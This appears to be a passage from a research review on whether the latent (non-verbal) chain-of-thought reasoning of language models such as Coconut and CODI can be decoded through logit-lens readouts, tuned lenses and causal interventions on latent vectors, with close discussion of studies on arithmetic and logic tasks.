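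These figures measure accuracy, not how readable the latent thoughts are. Shen and colleagues describe decoded latent thoughts as meaningless for only one of these variants, the student that never learned to write steps. Their experiments therefore suggest why CODI reasons well, but they do not establish which part of its training makes its latent thoughts readable. Practice at writing steps is the most likely candidate, because adding it to that student's training restored most of the lost accuracy.

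### Reserved tokens with no prior meaning

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) introduces Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a method that starts with symbols that have no connection to language. It adds 64 reserved tokens with random embeddings to the vocabulary, and the model reasons by writing a sequence of up to 128 of them before it answers. These are not latent thoughts in the strict sense, because the model picks a token at each step, but they are no easier for a reader to understand than a vector.

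Random embeddings are useless to the model at first, so a warm-up teaches it to use them. The input consists of the question, the gold trace, a sequence of reserved tokens and the answer. In the first round, the program chooses the reserved tokens at random. A mask lets them draw on the gold trace through attention but hides the trace from the answer. The loss is

L = −log p(reserved tokens) − log p(answer)

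Any information that passes from the trace to the answer must therefore go through the hidden states at the reserved tokens. In information-theoretic terms,

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

where I measures shared information, C is the trace, Y the answer, X the question, Z the sequence of reserved tokens and H the hidden states at those tokens. The model then practises without the trace, by generating reserved tokens from the question alone and learning to give the correct answer after them. Ramji and colleagues alternate between the two exercises for three rounds.

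In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a second language model scores several responses to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, together with the reserved tokens that led to them. This stage doesn't reward the tokens for resembling written reasoning, although a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its state after the warm-up.

On 500 competition-style maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 90.8% with an average of 144 generated tokens. A version trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with an average of 1,671. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning left the model at 82.0%, slightly below the 82.4% it had scored before any of this training. Even the method with the loosest tie to language therefore needed written reasoning for training, though the model did not have to keep reasoning in that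 form.

Shuffling the reserved tokens reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so the model depends on their order or position. The tokens' frequencies also came to follow a power law, as word frequencies do in natural languages. Ramji and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a learned reasoning language, but frequencies cannot show whether a token has the same meaning in different problems.

Knowing what each of the 64 tokens means would not reveal everything the model uses. Each token can carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, but the model also uses the hidden states at those positions to produce its answer, and these can contain far more.

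### Codes with a built-in text decoder

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, also teach a model new tokens, but try to make them readable by design. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, first turns a written trace into an image. An encoder from a system for reading text in images compresses the picture into a short series of vectors h(i). The method then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors c(1) to c(K):

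code(i) = the k that minimises ‖h(i) + noise − c(k)‖

The noise helps bring more of the codebook into use. A text decoder learns to reconstruct the original trace from the codes, and its errors shape both the encoder's vectors and the codebook. The codes must therefore preserve enough of the text for the decoder to recover it, even though they come from pictures rather than word embeddings.

The language model then learns the codes as additional vocabulary. Chang, Liu and colleagues first keep the model's own weights fixed and train only small layers that connect the codes to it, so that it can continue a sequence of codes with the matching text. They then train the full model to write codes followed by an answer, using the ordinary next-token loss. The decoder keeps learning to translate the codes, but they prevent its errors from changing the language model so that learning to translate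 does not interfere with reasoning.

Readability returns as a pressure during reinforcement learning, where the reward is

R = R(answer) + λ(process) R(process) + λ(format) R(format)

For R(process), the decoder translates the model's codes into text, and a separate, fixed language model uses that text to answer the original question. If the answer is correct, the first model receives an additional reward. The format term checks that the first model's codes and answer appear between the right markers.

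This design gives overseers a translation without their having to build a tool afterwards. But R(process) only weakly tests whether the translation is accurate. The fixed model sees the question and may solve it without help from the text. Even if the text helps, it might describe a valid solution other than the one the first model used. A stronger test would be to patch the codes and check whether the answer changes as their translation predicts.

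### Distance from word embeddings

Several of these studies measure how far latent thoughts lie from word embeddings. Wei and colleagues varied the number of latent steps in Coconut, with two latent thoughts per step, and compared a successful five-step model with one whose training had collapsed:

| Setting | Average distance between latent thoughts | Average distance from the centre of the vocabulary |
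|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| 2 steps | 23.46 | 28.82 |
| 4 steps | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| 5 steps | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| 5 steps, collapsed | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| 5 steps with SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

The collapsed model's latent thoughts lay farthest from the vocabulary, but those of the one-step model, which had not collapsed, were nearly as far away. SIM-CoT's thoughts were slightly farther from the vocabulary than the ordinary five-step model's, although SIM-CoT explicitly trains them to be decodable. The distance between a model's latent thoughts distinguishes the collapsed model much more clearly, because its thoughts had become almost identical.

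Raw distances are also hard to compare across models. Cui and colleagues report that latent thought vectors have an average length of 24.42 in GPT-2 and 44.08 in Llama 3.2 1B, but most of the difference arises because Llama's vectors have 2,048 dimensions and GPT-2's have 768. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of dimensions gives 0.88 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama. In CODI, the distance to the embeddings could also differ considerably between the hidden state, which Shen and colleagues decode, and the transformed vector that the network receives as its next input.

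Other studies plot the vectors along the two or three directions in which they vary most. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Coconut's latent thoughts lie far from the word embeddings in such a plot, which the paper interprets as a lack of alignment with the token space. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026) ties latent thoughts comparatively closely to language by training them to predict distributions over the vocabulary, yet on a competition maths problem they still formed a cluster separate from the hidden states of written tokens. These plots omit nearly all of the dimensions, so vectors that look separate may still share the directions that matter for decoding.

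Ordinary hidden states are also far from word embeddings. Deng and colleagues found a wide gap between the embeddings of Llama 3.2 1B and its last-layer hidden states, even though the model turns those states into words. They argue that the gap makes hidden states poor inputs, since the early layers learned to process embeddings. Zhang and colleagues expect the mismatch to be worse in models with more than about 7 billion parameters, which usually have separate input and output matrices. Distance from the embeddings may therefore indicate how easily a model can use a vector as input, but a vocabulary readout depends on how the vector interacts with the output matrix W.

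The distance of a hidden state h from the word embeddings and the word ranking it produces can change independently. Doubling h moves it away from the embeddings but also doubles every score in W h, so the ranking stays the same. Tan and colleagues found that the embeddings of most pretrained models are centred near zero, so rotating h around zero barely changes its distance from the vocabulary's centre, yet can replace every word at the top of the ranking.

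## Reading latent thoughts through the model's vocabulary

A vocabulary readout of latent thoughts can reveal how a model reasons only if the model needs those thoughts, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this before decoding any. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six latent thoughts, on school maths problems and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. Each puzzle lists facts about made-up categories, such as "Brimpuses are grimpuses", and the model has to decide whether an individual belongs to one of them.

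### Whether the model needs its latent thoughts

In an early-stopping test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe forced the model to answer by inserting the closing marker after zero to five latent thoughts. They then compared that answer with the one it gave after all six. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent thoughts as with six. On average, they needed at most 4% of their thoughts to reach an answer that further thoughts did not change, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

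They also replaced each latent thought with the average thought at that position across many problems, which removes anything specific to the problem. Accuracy on the puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Yet latent reasoning models do beat models trained only on answers, at least on ProsQA. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe borrowed a design from a December 2025 study of CODI. They trained each model to answer immediately, write out its steps or use latent thoughts, depending on a marker after the question, so all three modes share the same weights and training data. GPT-2 trained on answers alone scored 76.0% on ProsQA. The three-mode Coconut version scored 94.2% both with and without latent thoughts, so the gain came from the training, not the latent thoughts.

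A solver can answer every PrOntoQA problem without logical reasoning by starting from the named individual and, at each fork, moving to the category that belongs to the most other categories. This is roughly the category that the question mentions most often.

The ProsQA result undermines an earlier interpretation by Hao and colleagues, who decoded probabilities for several categories from Coconut's latent thoughts and suggested that the model explores several paths in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top-ranked category was the model's final answer, already present in the first thought. The decoded words were correct, but the model was probably not exploring several paths in parallel.

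The models do depend on their latent thoughts in school maths, but to very different degrees. The last column below comes from the separately trained three-mode models.

| Model | Share of thoughts needed for a stable answer | Change in accuracy with average thoughts | Gain from latent thoughts over answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | −26.0 points | −0.3 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | −31.5 points | +5.9 points |
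| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 22.5% | −5.8 points | +0.9 points |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7% | −25.0 points | −2.4 points |

Training a model to answer immediately probably teaches it to do more of the work while it reads the question, which would explain why the last two columns seem to conflict. The three-mode Coconut on GPT-2 scored 22.1% with latent thoughts, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the ordinary versions, and only on school maths.

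### Searching for the gold trace

One of their maths problems concerns Carmen, who takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question is how long this took. The gold trace has three steps:

10 × 3 = 30

5 × 8 = 40

30 + 40 = 70

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's six latent thoughts and to a seventh hidden state, which the model computes just before the closing marker and does not feed back. They kept the ten highest-scoring tokens for each. Some of these were:

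| Hidden state | Tokens, from highest to lowest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | the symbol that precedes an answer, 3, 10, …, 30 |
| 2 | 30, −20, 20, …, 300 |
| 3 | an end-of-text marker, …, "whereas", …, "plus" |
| 4 | the answer symbol, 5, 8, …, 20 |
| 5 | 40, 7.0, 44, …, 4 |
| 6 | the answer symbol, 30, …, 332 |
| 7 | 70, 70, 74, …, 370 |

The search works backwards from the answer. The last step adds 30 and 40, so both numbers must appear in earlier states. The number 40 ranks first in the fifth list, and 30 ranks first in the second. The 40 comes from 5 and 8, which are both in the fourth list, and the 30 comes from 3 and 10, which are both in the first. The search counts the complete trace as found because the numbers used in each calculation appear before its result.

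Coconut on GPT-2 passed this test for 54% of the problems it answered correctly. Most problems can be solved in more than one way, and accepting other known solutions raised the figure to 65%. Also accepting numbers from the question as operands, even if no latent thought contained them, raised it to 93%. The other three models passed for 65% to 71% of their correct answers under this loosest criterion, but for only 8% to 17% when numbers from the question did not count. Their latent thoughts mostly contain readable intermediate results, without the numbers that produced them.

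Ten tokens per state might be enough to find almost any trace by chance. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five traces of the same length taken at random from other problems. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases.

This baseline is too lenient for the loosest criterion, because a question contains most of the operands in its own gold trace but few of those in a trace from another problem. In Carmen's case, only the 30 and the 40 remain to be found, and a one-step problem passes almost automatically. Wrong traces built from the question's own numbers would have been a stricter comparison.

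The success rate also fell on longer problems. With GPT-2, under the loosest criterion, it dropped from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems for Coconut, and from 85% to 20% for CODI. This decline is larger than we would expect just from longer traces having more intermediate results to find. A two-step problem has one intermediate result and a five-step problem has four. If the search found each one independently at the two-step rate, it would recover 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of the five-step traces for Coconut and 0.85⁴ ≈ 52% for CODI.

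Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined correctly answered problems where the search failed, and argue that their figures are a lower bound. In a problem about crabs, the gold trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. Coconut's readouts contained 36, 40 and 46 but no 76, which suggests that it added all three at once. In another problem, the gold trace writes 30% as 30/100, and the readout showed only 30. Both failures reflect limits of the search rather than alien reasoning. But the free operands inflate the loosest figures, so those aren't clearly a lower bound.

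The search also found a gold trace for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. One problem asks how much money Bailey had before receiving $5 a week for 8 weeks and ending up with $100. The correct calculation is 100 − 40 = 60, but Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140. The readouts showed 40 and then 140, and 60 ranked only sixth at the answer. The model had apparently added the allowance instead of subtracting it.

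Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the lower rate on wrong answers as evidence that the models follow the gold trace when they answer correctly. But the method itself produces part of the gap, because the search requires the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always true when the model answers correctly, but it was true for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers. Among the wrong answers that met this requirement, the search's success rate must have been roughly twice the rate for all wrong answers.

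### Checking a step by changing the question

Backtracking needs a known solution, which an overseer will often lack. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, builds a trace from the readouts alone. It takes the highest-scoring whole number in each hidden state as the result of a step. It then lists every calculation that would give this number, using numbers from the question, earlier results and nearby readouts. To test a candidate, it changes a number in the question and checks whether the readout changes to the value the calculation would now give.

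In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the question asks for that total. The third latent thought of CODI on Llama 3.2 1B decoded to 17. Two calculations could produce this number, and they make different predictions when the question changes:

| Change to the question | If the step is 22 − 5 | If the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | Actual readout |
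|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three. The method then verified 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth latent thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, and joined the three steps into a trace.

The readouts also matched a wrong answer. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals, the two friends should have had 38 together, but the fifth thought decoded to 40 and the model answered 400 instead of 380. An overseer who saw the 40 could have predicted the wrong answer.

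However, 39 was already the top number in the second thought, before 17 appeared in the third. The model may have computed the sum without first storing Izzy's total, or stored that total where the lens could not show it. Forward chaining found no calculation for the early 39 and left it out, so the final trace is more orderly than the readouts.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the method on 460 problems, testing each candidate step with three altered questions. For Coconut on GPT-2, they recovered a verified trace for 93% of correct answers when at least one of the three tests had to succeed, 84% when at least two had to and 67% when all three had to. The 67% figure is the most informative, because the false candidate in the medals problem also passed one test. Verified traces were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers.

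Changing the base model from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B changed the figure by at most 8 points for CODI but lowered it by up to 49 points for Coconut. Coconut on Llama is also the model whose performance falls least when average vectors replace its latent thoughts, so it may do more of its computation outside them, leaving less in them to find. Its lower figure therefore may not mean that larger models are harder to read.

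Forward chaining is better evidence than backtracking because it makes predictions that could fail, but it doesn't show that the model uses the decoded number. Changing the question changes every hidden state that depends on it, including by-products that no later computation uses. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their traces as plausible hypotheses about how the model reached its answer. To show that the model uses the number, researchers have to change the latent thought itself, as the six CODI researchers did.

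### Other readouts of CODI

Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's latent thoughts when they introduced the model. They counted an intermediate result as found if it was among the top five tokens. The success rate was 83.9% for two-step problems, between the rates for one-step and three-step problems. They also listed the ten tokens that each thought attended to most, which often included the operands missing from the vocabulary readout.

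To test whether the decoded numbers were all that CODI had learned, Shen and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to write only such numbers before its answer, for example "20, 7, 27" and then the answer 9. This model scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. They concluded that CODI learns more than its decoded results contain. That is probably right, but CODI had also trained on full written traces, which might account for some of the difference.

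*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on a task in which each step applies a formula to the previous result, so only one trace is valid. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the model encoded intermediate results in chains of fewer than three steps but omitted the middle ones in longer chains. The model computed the last step at the answer rather than in a latent thought. This fits the steep decline Dilgren and Wiegreffe found on long problems.

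Some of CODI's six thoughts may also repeat the same information. In *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the thoughts of the GPT-2 version of CODI across 100 problems. The average cosine similarity was 0.693 among the odd-numbered thoughts and 0.800 among the even-numbered ones, but only 0.250 between the two groups. In one problem, a brooch costs $500 for material and $800 for labour, plus 10% of the total for insurance. All three even-numbered thoughts decoded to 130, the cost of the insurance. The subtotal, 1300, was not among CODI's top three tokens, and the model answered 1330 instead of 1430.

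SIM-CoT gave the same wrong answer, and its last three thoughts had identical top tokens, with 1300 ranked first. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training, which matches each thought to one written step. Since 99% of the training problems have fewer than six steps, the last thoughts usually have nothing to match. Their method, PMPS, instead aligns the latent thoughts as a group with the hidden states of written reasoning. Its second thought decoded to 1300 and its fourth to 130, and its answer was correct. PMPS has no target tokens for its latent thoughts, so a model can produce readable numbers without being directly trained to. But this is a single example, and the hidden states used for alignment come from gold traces.

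**The tuned lens on CODI.** If the plain logit lens misses content because a hidden state uses different coordinates, a tuned lens might recover it. A series of forum posts tested this on CODI with Llama 3.2 1B. In the first experiment, a tuned lens fitted to ordinary text tokens worked better than one fitted to CODI's own latent thoughts. The author took this as a sign that latent thoughts stay close to the geometry of text.

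A less interesting explanation is that a tuned lens learns to reproduce the final layer's readout. For ordinary text, that readout predicts the next word, but for a latent thought it may be punctuation or an end-of-reasoning marker, because the model has never had to turn the thought into a word. A lens fitted to latent thoughts then learns to reproduce those tokens, and the author did find that it mirrored the final layer.

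In the same experiment, the tuned lens reportedly revealed the final answer, 10, where the plain lens showed only the intermediate results 8 and 16. But in the problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people and then each member recruits 2 more, so the correct total is 24. Either the model answered wrongly and the lens revealed that wrong answer, or the match with 10 is a coincidence.

Later posts do not settle where CODI stores its answer. In *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2*, the final answer was easiest to find in the second and fourth thoughts with every tuned lens tested, but a probe trained to tell final answers from intermediate results responded most to the third and fifth. The probe's accuracy is hard to interpret, according to the same post, because its training data contained about four intermediate results for every final answer. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #3* applied both kinds of lens to the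 differences between pairs of thoughts and found no clear pattern. In *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4*, the direction in which the hidden states varied most seemed to track the end-of-reasoning marker at every latent position. The largest differences between CODI's states may therefore relate more to when to stop reasoning than to arithmetic.

### Larger models with no latent training

All of these models learned latent reasoning from gold traces. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) decoded latent thoughts from three larger models that had no training in latent reasoning: Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and OLMo3-32B-Think. These three normally write long chains of reasoning. LaTER first runs them on their own hidden states for a while, then lets them reason in text as usual.

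An untrained model can't be expected to accept its own output states as input, so LaTER converts them:

e(t+1) = A h(t), where A ≈ W⁺ E

Here W is the output matrix, W⁺ its pseudo-inverse (the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has) and E the matrix of input embeddings. The conversion turns a state for which "12" would have been the highest-scoring token into roughly the embedding of "12". This builds the next input from the vocabulary's embeddings, but no training has made the content of the thoughts correspond to reasoning steps.

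The readouts contained no solution steps. Early thoughts often decoded to empty strings or line breaks, and later ones often decoded to the markers that end a model's reasoning or reply. LaTER never feeds these decoded tokens back into the model, so they cannot have caused the pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues infer that the vectors approach a state the model would treat as an ending, rather than drifting at random.

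The model switches from latent thoughts to text when the readout's top token is an ending marker or when its entropy, a measure of how widely the readout spreads its probability, rises above 7. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3-14B improved from 70.0% to 73.3% and used 32% fewer tokens. DeepSeek's model fell from 33.3% to 30.0%, and OLMo's stayed at 60.0%.

Qwen's gain does not show that its latent thoughts contain reasoning the lens failed to decode. The model still wrote about 10,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning afterwards, and the latent thoughts might help merely by changing how that text begins. Replacing them with meaningless vectors would test this, but Li, Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

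Entropy also doesn't show whether the thoughts are correct. On an AIME problem about the number of ways to fill three rows of a sudoku grid, entropy never rose above 1.625 during the latent stretch, which would normally suggest confidence. The model then left out a factor of 6³ in its written calculation and answered 66, while the same model without latent thoughts correctly answered 81.

### What a list of top tokens leaves out

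The logit lens can show only single tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe restricted forward chaining to 460 of the 1,319 test problems, largely because the method needs distinct numbers that are each one token long. In backtracking, they let the first non-zero whole-number token stand for a longer number, so "5" counts as 0.5. School maths suits the lens unusually well, whereas a latent thought containing a plan, or a doubt about an earlier step, might have no single token to express it.

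A vector can also affect a model through directions that no token matches closely. For example, researchers can make a model perform a task by adding a function vector to its hidden states. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes cases in which these vectors work even though the logit lens does not decode them. It repeats the analysis with a tuned lens to rule out the possibility that the information was present in slightly different coordinates. Latent thoughts could contain similar instructions for later layers, which a list of top tokens would not reveal.

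Even among tokens, the top ten may be a small part of the readout. For three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four models, ten tokens covered at least 90% of the probability in a typical problem. CODI on Llama 3.2 1B needed the top 5,000. *Lapras* (2026), a study of a language model for time series, expresses this spread as an effective number of tokens:

N = 2^H

where H is the average entropy in bits. In one example, N was about 22 for the model's six latent thoughts. *Lapras* interprets this as a sign that each thought keeps several possible continuations open. But training never required these probabilities to be accurate. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that logit lens readouts of intermediate states can be poorly calibrated for the same reason, and treats them as evidence of what can be decoded and not of what causes the output. A broad readout could mean that a thought holds many options,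 or only that it was never meant to become a word.

### How far gold traces explain the success

Coconut and CODI learned from about 385,000 problems whose gold traces consist of bare equations, such as "10 × 3 = 30". Most intermediate results are therefore single tokens that the model has practised writing, and this practice probably carries over, at least in part, to the latent thoughts. LaTER's readouts fit this explanation, since models with no latent training produced blanks, line breaks and ending markers but no solution steps. However, those models also differ from CODI in size, problem difficulty and how they feed vectors back, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of gold traces.

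However, training on gold traces did not make everything in them readable. The traces contain operands, operators and results, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators, and they found few operands in three of their four models. If the latent thoughts simply imitated the written steps, operands and operators should appear too. Later steps depend on the results, which suggests that usefulness to the model also affects what becomes readable.

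The network's design may also make latent thoughts more readable. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so the logit lens measures how similar a latent thought is to each token's embedding, as *The Illusion of Superposition?* points out. Coconut feeds the thought straight back as the next input, so a vector that decodes to "30" resembles the input the model would have received had it written "30". The model's layers can already process such an input, which may lead training to favor readable vectors. This argument applies less directly to CODI, which passes each thought through a small network first. Coconut on GPT-2 was also the most readable of the four models, though one case is not enough to establish the cause.

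Latent thoughts can be readable even in a model that was not pretrained on ordinary text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe an earlier experiment with a two-layer Coconut model trained from scratch on a version of ProsQA. Its latent thoughts were more similar to the embeddings of categories reachable from the starting point than to those of unreachable ones. Because the words were made up, the lens worked by matching thoughts to the model's own vocabulary, not to natural language. It is unclear whether this holds for larger models.

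To isolate the role of gold traces, researchers would need a model that matches CODI's accuracy and relies as heavily on its latent thoughts, but was trained only on questions and answers. If its thoughts still decoded to 30, 40 and 70, and those of matched controls did not, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's warning about weaker natural-language priors would be much less convincing. In Aswal and colleagues' experiments, matched controls produced such readouts too.

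## Changing latent thoughts to see what they do

In December 2025, researchers studying CODI overwrote its latent thoughts to test whether the numbers they could decode from those thoughts affected the answer. They had trained the model, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, on school maths and commonsense questions.

They first measured how much the latent thoughts helped, using the three-mode design that Dilgren and Wiegreffe later borrowed. Unlike Shen and colleagues' comparison with an answers-only model, this design separates the benefit of latent thoughts from the benefit of practice at written reasoning.

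| Questions | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| Arithmetic word problems (MultiArith) | 67.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Commonsense | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Latent thoughts added 15.6 points on MultiArith, 4.9 on school maths, and nothing on commonsense questions. Even without them, the model could answer most of the questions it got right. The gain seems to depend on details of training, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode CODI, built on the same Llama model, did slightly worse on school maths with latent thoughts than without.

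### Locating the intermediate values

For the main experiments, the researchers wrote 20 templates for problems with three steps and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, which gave them 1,000 prompts. In one example, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 additional people. The steps are

3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

8 + 16 = 24

The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. The final answer, 24, did not appear in any latent vector. The researchers attributed this to CODI's training traces, which leave out the last step. Accuracy rose markedly when the model could complete five rounds of latent reasoning before answering, but a sixth round did not improve it further.

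The lens gave both intermediate values a high probability even when the model answered wrongly. The model might have made its mistake in the last step, or it might not have used the two values. Researchers can't tell which happened just by reading the vectors, but they can find out by replacing them.

### Replacing one vector at a time

The researchers chose ten sets of numbers and put each into all 20 templates. They then replaced one latent vector at a time with an average over other prompts with the same intermediate values, an average over prompts with different values, or a random vector.

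At the third and fifth positions, the same-value average left accuracy unchanged and the different-value average lowered it notably. At the other positions, neither average affected accuracy, so anything those vectors contribute is not specific to the problem. In the last two positions, even random vectors did not lower accuracy.

The researchers also tested whether the answer changed to the number that the new vector implied. In the team problem, the last step adds 8 to the value in the fifth vector. If they replace that vector with one from problems whose second value is 20, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28 instead of 24.

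Without a replacement, the model almost never gave the predicted answer. It gave that answer much more often when the vector was replaced with an average over prompts, whether from the same template or from other templates. Replacing the hidden states in every layer at that position had a similar effect. Random vectors produced the predicted answer far less often, which rules out disruption alone as the cause. The model still did not switch to the predicted answer very often, but the researchers had changed only one vector, and the question still implied the original answer.

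**Hiding the numbers in the question.** The model can also work directly from the question. To prevent this, the researchers ran 50 versions of each template with different numbers and averaged the question's hidden states across them. The averages preserve the problem's structure but obscure its numbers. When the model used these averages, it almost never answered correctly.

They then put the original latent vectors back in, which restored accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on untouched prompts. Averaged vectors from other prompts with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but averages from prompts with different values restored no accuracy. The two intermediate values therefore seem to account for nearly everything the latent vectors contribute to these answers.

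The missing 35 points are harder to explain. The researchers found signs that the model computes part of the solution while it reads the question, so it may normally combine this work with its latent thoughts. Some templates may also need a number from the question in their last step, in which case the two intermediate values would not be enough.

Every template had exactly two intermediate values, so it was easy to know what to look for and where. The researchers did not know whether similar structure would appear in less orderly problems, where the steps may be ambiguous or may not involve numbers.

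### Alternating storage and calculation

*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in the GPT-2 version of CODI, in which odd-numbered latent steps perform calculations and even-numbered steps store the results. Goyal and colleagues found features that represent numbers using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a few active features from a large learned list. Disturbing these features did the most damage at the even steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the odd steps.

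The researchers considered the two sets of results largely consistent. But in their model, the third and fifth vectors mattered, and replacing the even-numbered ones with averages had no effect.

The contradiction may come only from different ways of counting the vectors. The six researchers count the vector at the opening marker as the first, so six rounds give them seven vectors. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #1*, a forum post that reuses their model, finds the intermediate values most often at positions 2 and 4. Its count seems to start from 0, so these would be the third and fifth vectors in the researchers' count. If *Scratchpad Thinking* also starts one vector later, both studies find the stored values in the same places.

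Other evidence from GPT-2 is no clearer about what each position does. *neverix's shortform* reproduced the alternation but found intermediate results at the odd positions and apparently random characters at the even ones, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues decoded a repeated intermediate result from the even ones. neverix also averaged attention over all layers and heads, and found that odd positions attended to the numbers in a calculation, even positions attended mostly to the position just before them, and later calculations drew on the even positions. This would fit a model that copies each result into the next vector and reads it from there, but attention patterns alone can't show that the copy matters.

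The alternation may not be specific to CODI, because Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in control models without CODI's training objective. The more general finding that latent steps differ in importance has better support. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* changed one step at a time in both Coconut and CODI, and found that some steps influence the answer much more than others and that information can skip over steps.

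### Short and long chains of calculation

The task in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, by Liang and Pan, allows only one valid trace. Each step multiplies the previous result by a new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

s(1) = x(1)

s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent thoughts on two-step arithmetic problems. For the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 50, and the second step gives the answer, 14 × 3 + 1 = 43. They found the intermediate result, here 14, at all six thoughts with both the logit lens and linear probes.

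They then swapped hidden states between pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate results. For example, the inputs 1, 19 and 3 give an intermediate result of 20 and an answer of 61 − 50 = 11. If the model uses the state it receives from this problem, its answer should change from 43 to 11.

In a separate test, they stopped the answer position from attending to any of the latent thoughts or the markers around them. Accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8% on problems the model normally solved. They then made one position at a time visible again.

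| Position | Swap produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position visible |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| First latent thought | 80.1% | 87% |
| Second latent thought | 71.5% | 97% |
| Fifth latent thought | 0.5% | 47% |
| Sixth latent thought | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | 0% | 4% |

The intermediate result can be decoded from the fifth latent thought, and the model could still solve almost half of the problems when that was the only latent thought it could read. The swaps alone suggest that the fifth thought is irrelevant, but the original result was still available to the answer position from earlier thoughts, which probably hid the effect of changing the fifth.

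The opening marker shows the reverse pattern. Swapping its state changed most answers, but the model could hardly use that state directly at the answer position. Probes found the intermediate result at the marker after the second layer, before the model had fed any vector back. On these short problems, the model seems to do the first calculation while reading the question, and its latent thoughts mainly carry the result forward.

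The last input reaches the answer by a different route. Liang and Pan corrupted this input, then restored parts of the model's state from a clean run. Restoring the latent thoughts recovered none of the lost accuracy, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. The model combines the two inputs to the final calculation only at the answer position.

On three-step problems, most of the trained models still formed both intermediate results, though in some runs only the later one could be decoded. On problems with four or more steps, CODI usually kept only the last one or two intermediate results. In a five-step problem, for example, the second-to-last intermediate result appeared in the early latent thoughts and the last one appeared towards the end. This pattern held for problems of up to 31 steps, and varying the number of latent thoughts between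 1 and 20 did not reliably make the model represent more of the chain.

The arithmetic helps explain why the model can drop earlier results. If an input is 10, the next state is the remainder of 10s + 1, which can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41. Fifty possible states have become five, and no later step can recover the difference. In general, an input x reduces the number of possible states to

50 / gcd(x, 50)

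where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and so merge some states. In a long chain, one of the last few steps has usually discarded much of the earlier history, and the model can often predict the answer from a rough summary of that history and the most recent inputs.

When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no input could merge states. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer decodable. They found the same contrast with arbitrary functions on 50 states. On chains of seven and nine steps, the last intermediate result remained decodable when some of the functions merged states, but not when all of them were reversible.

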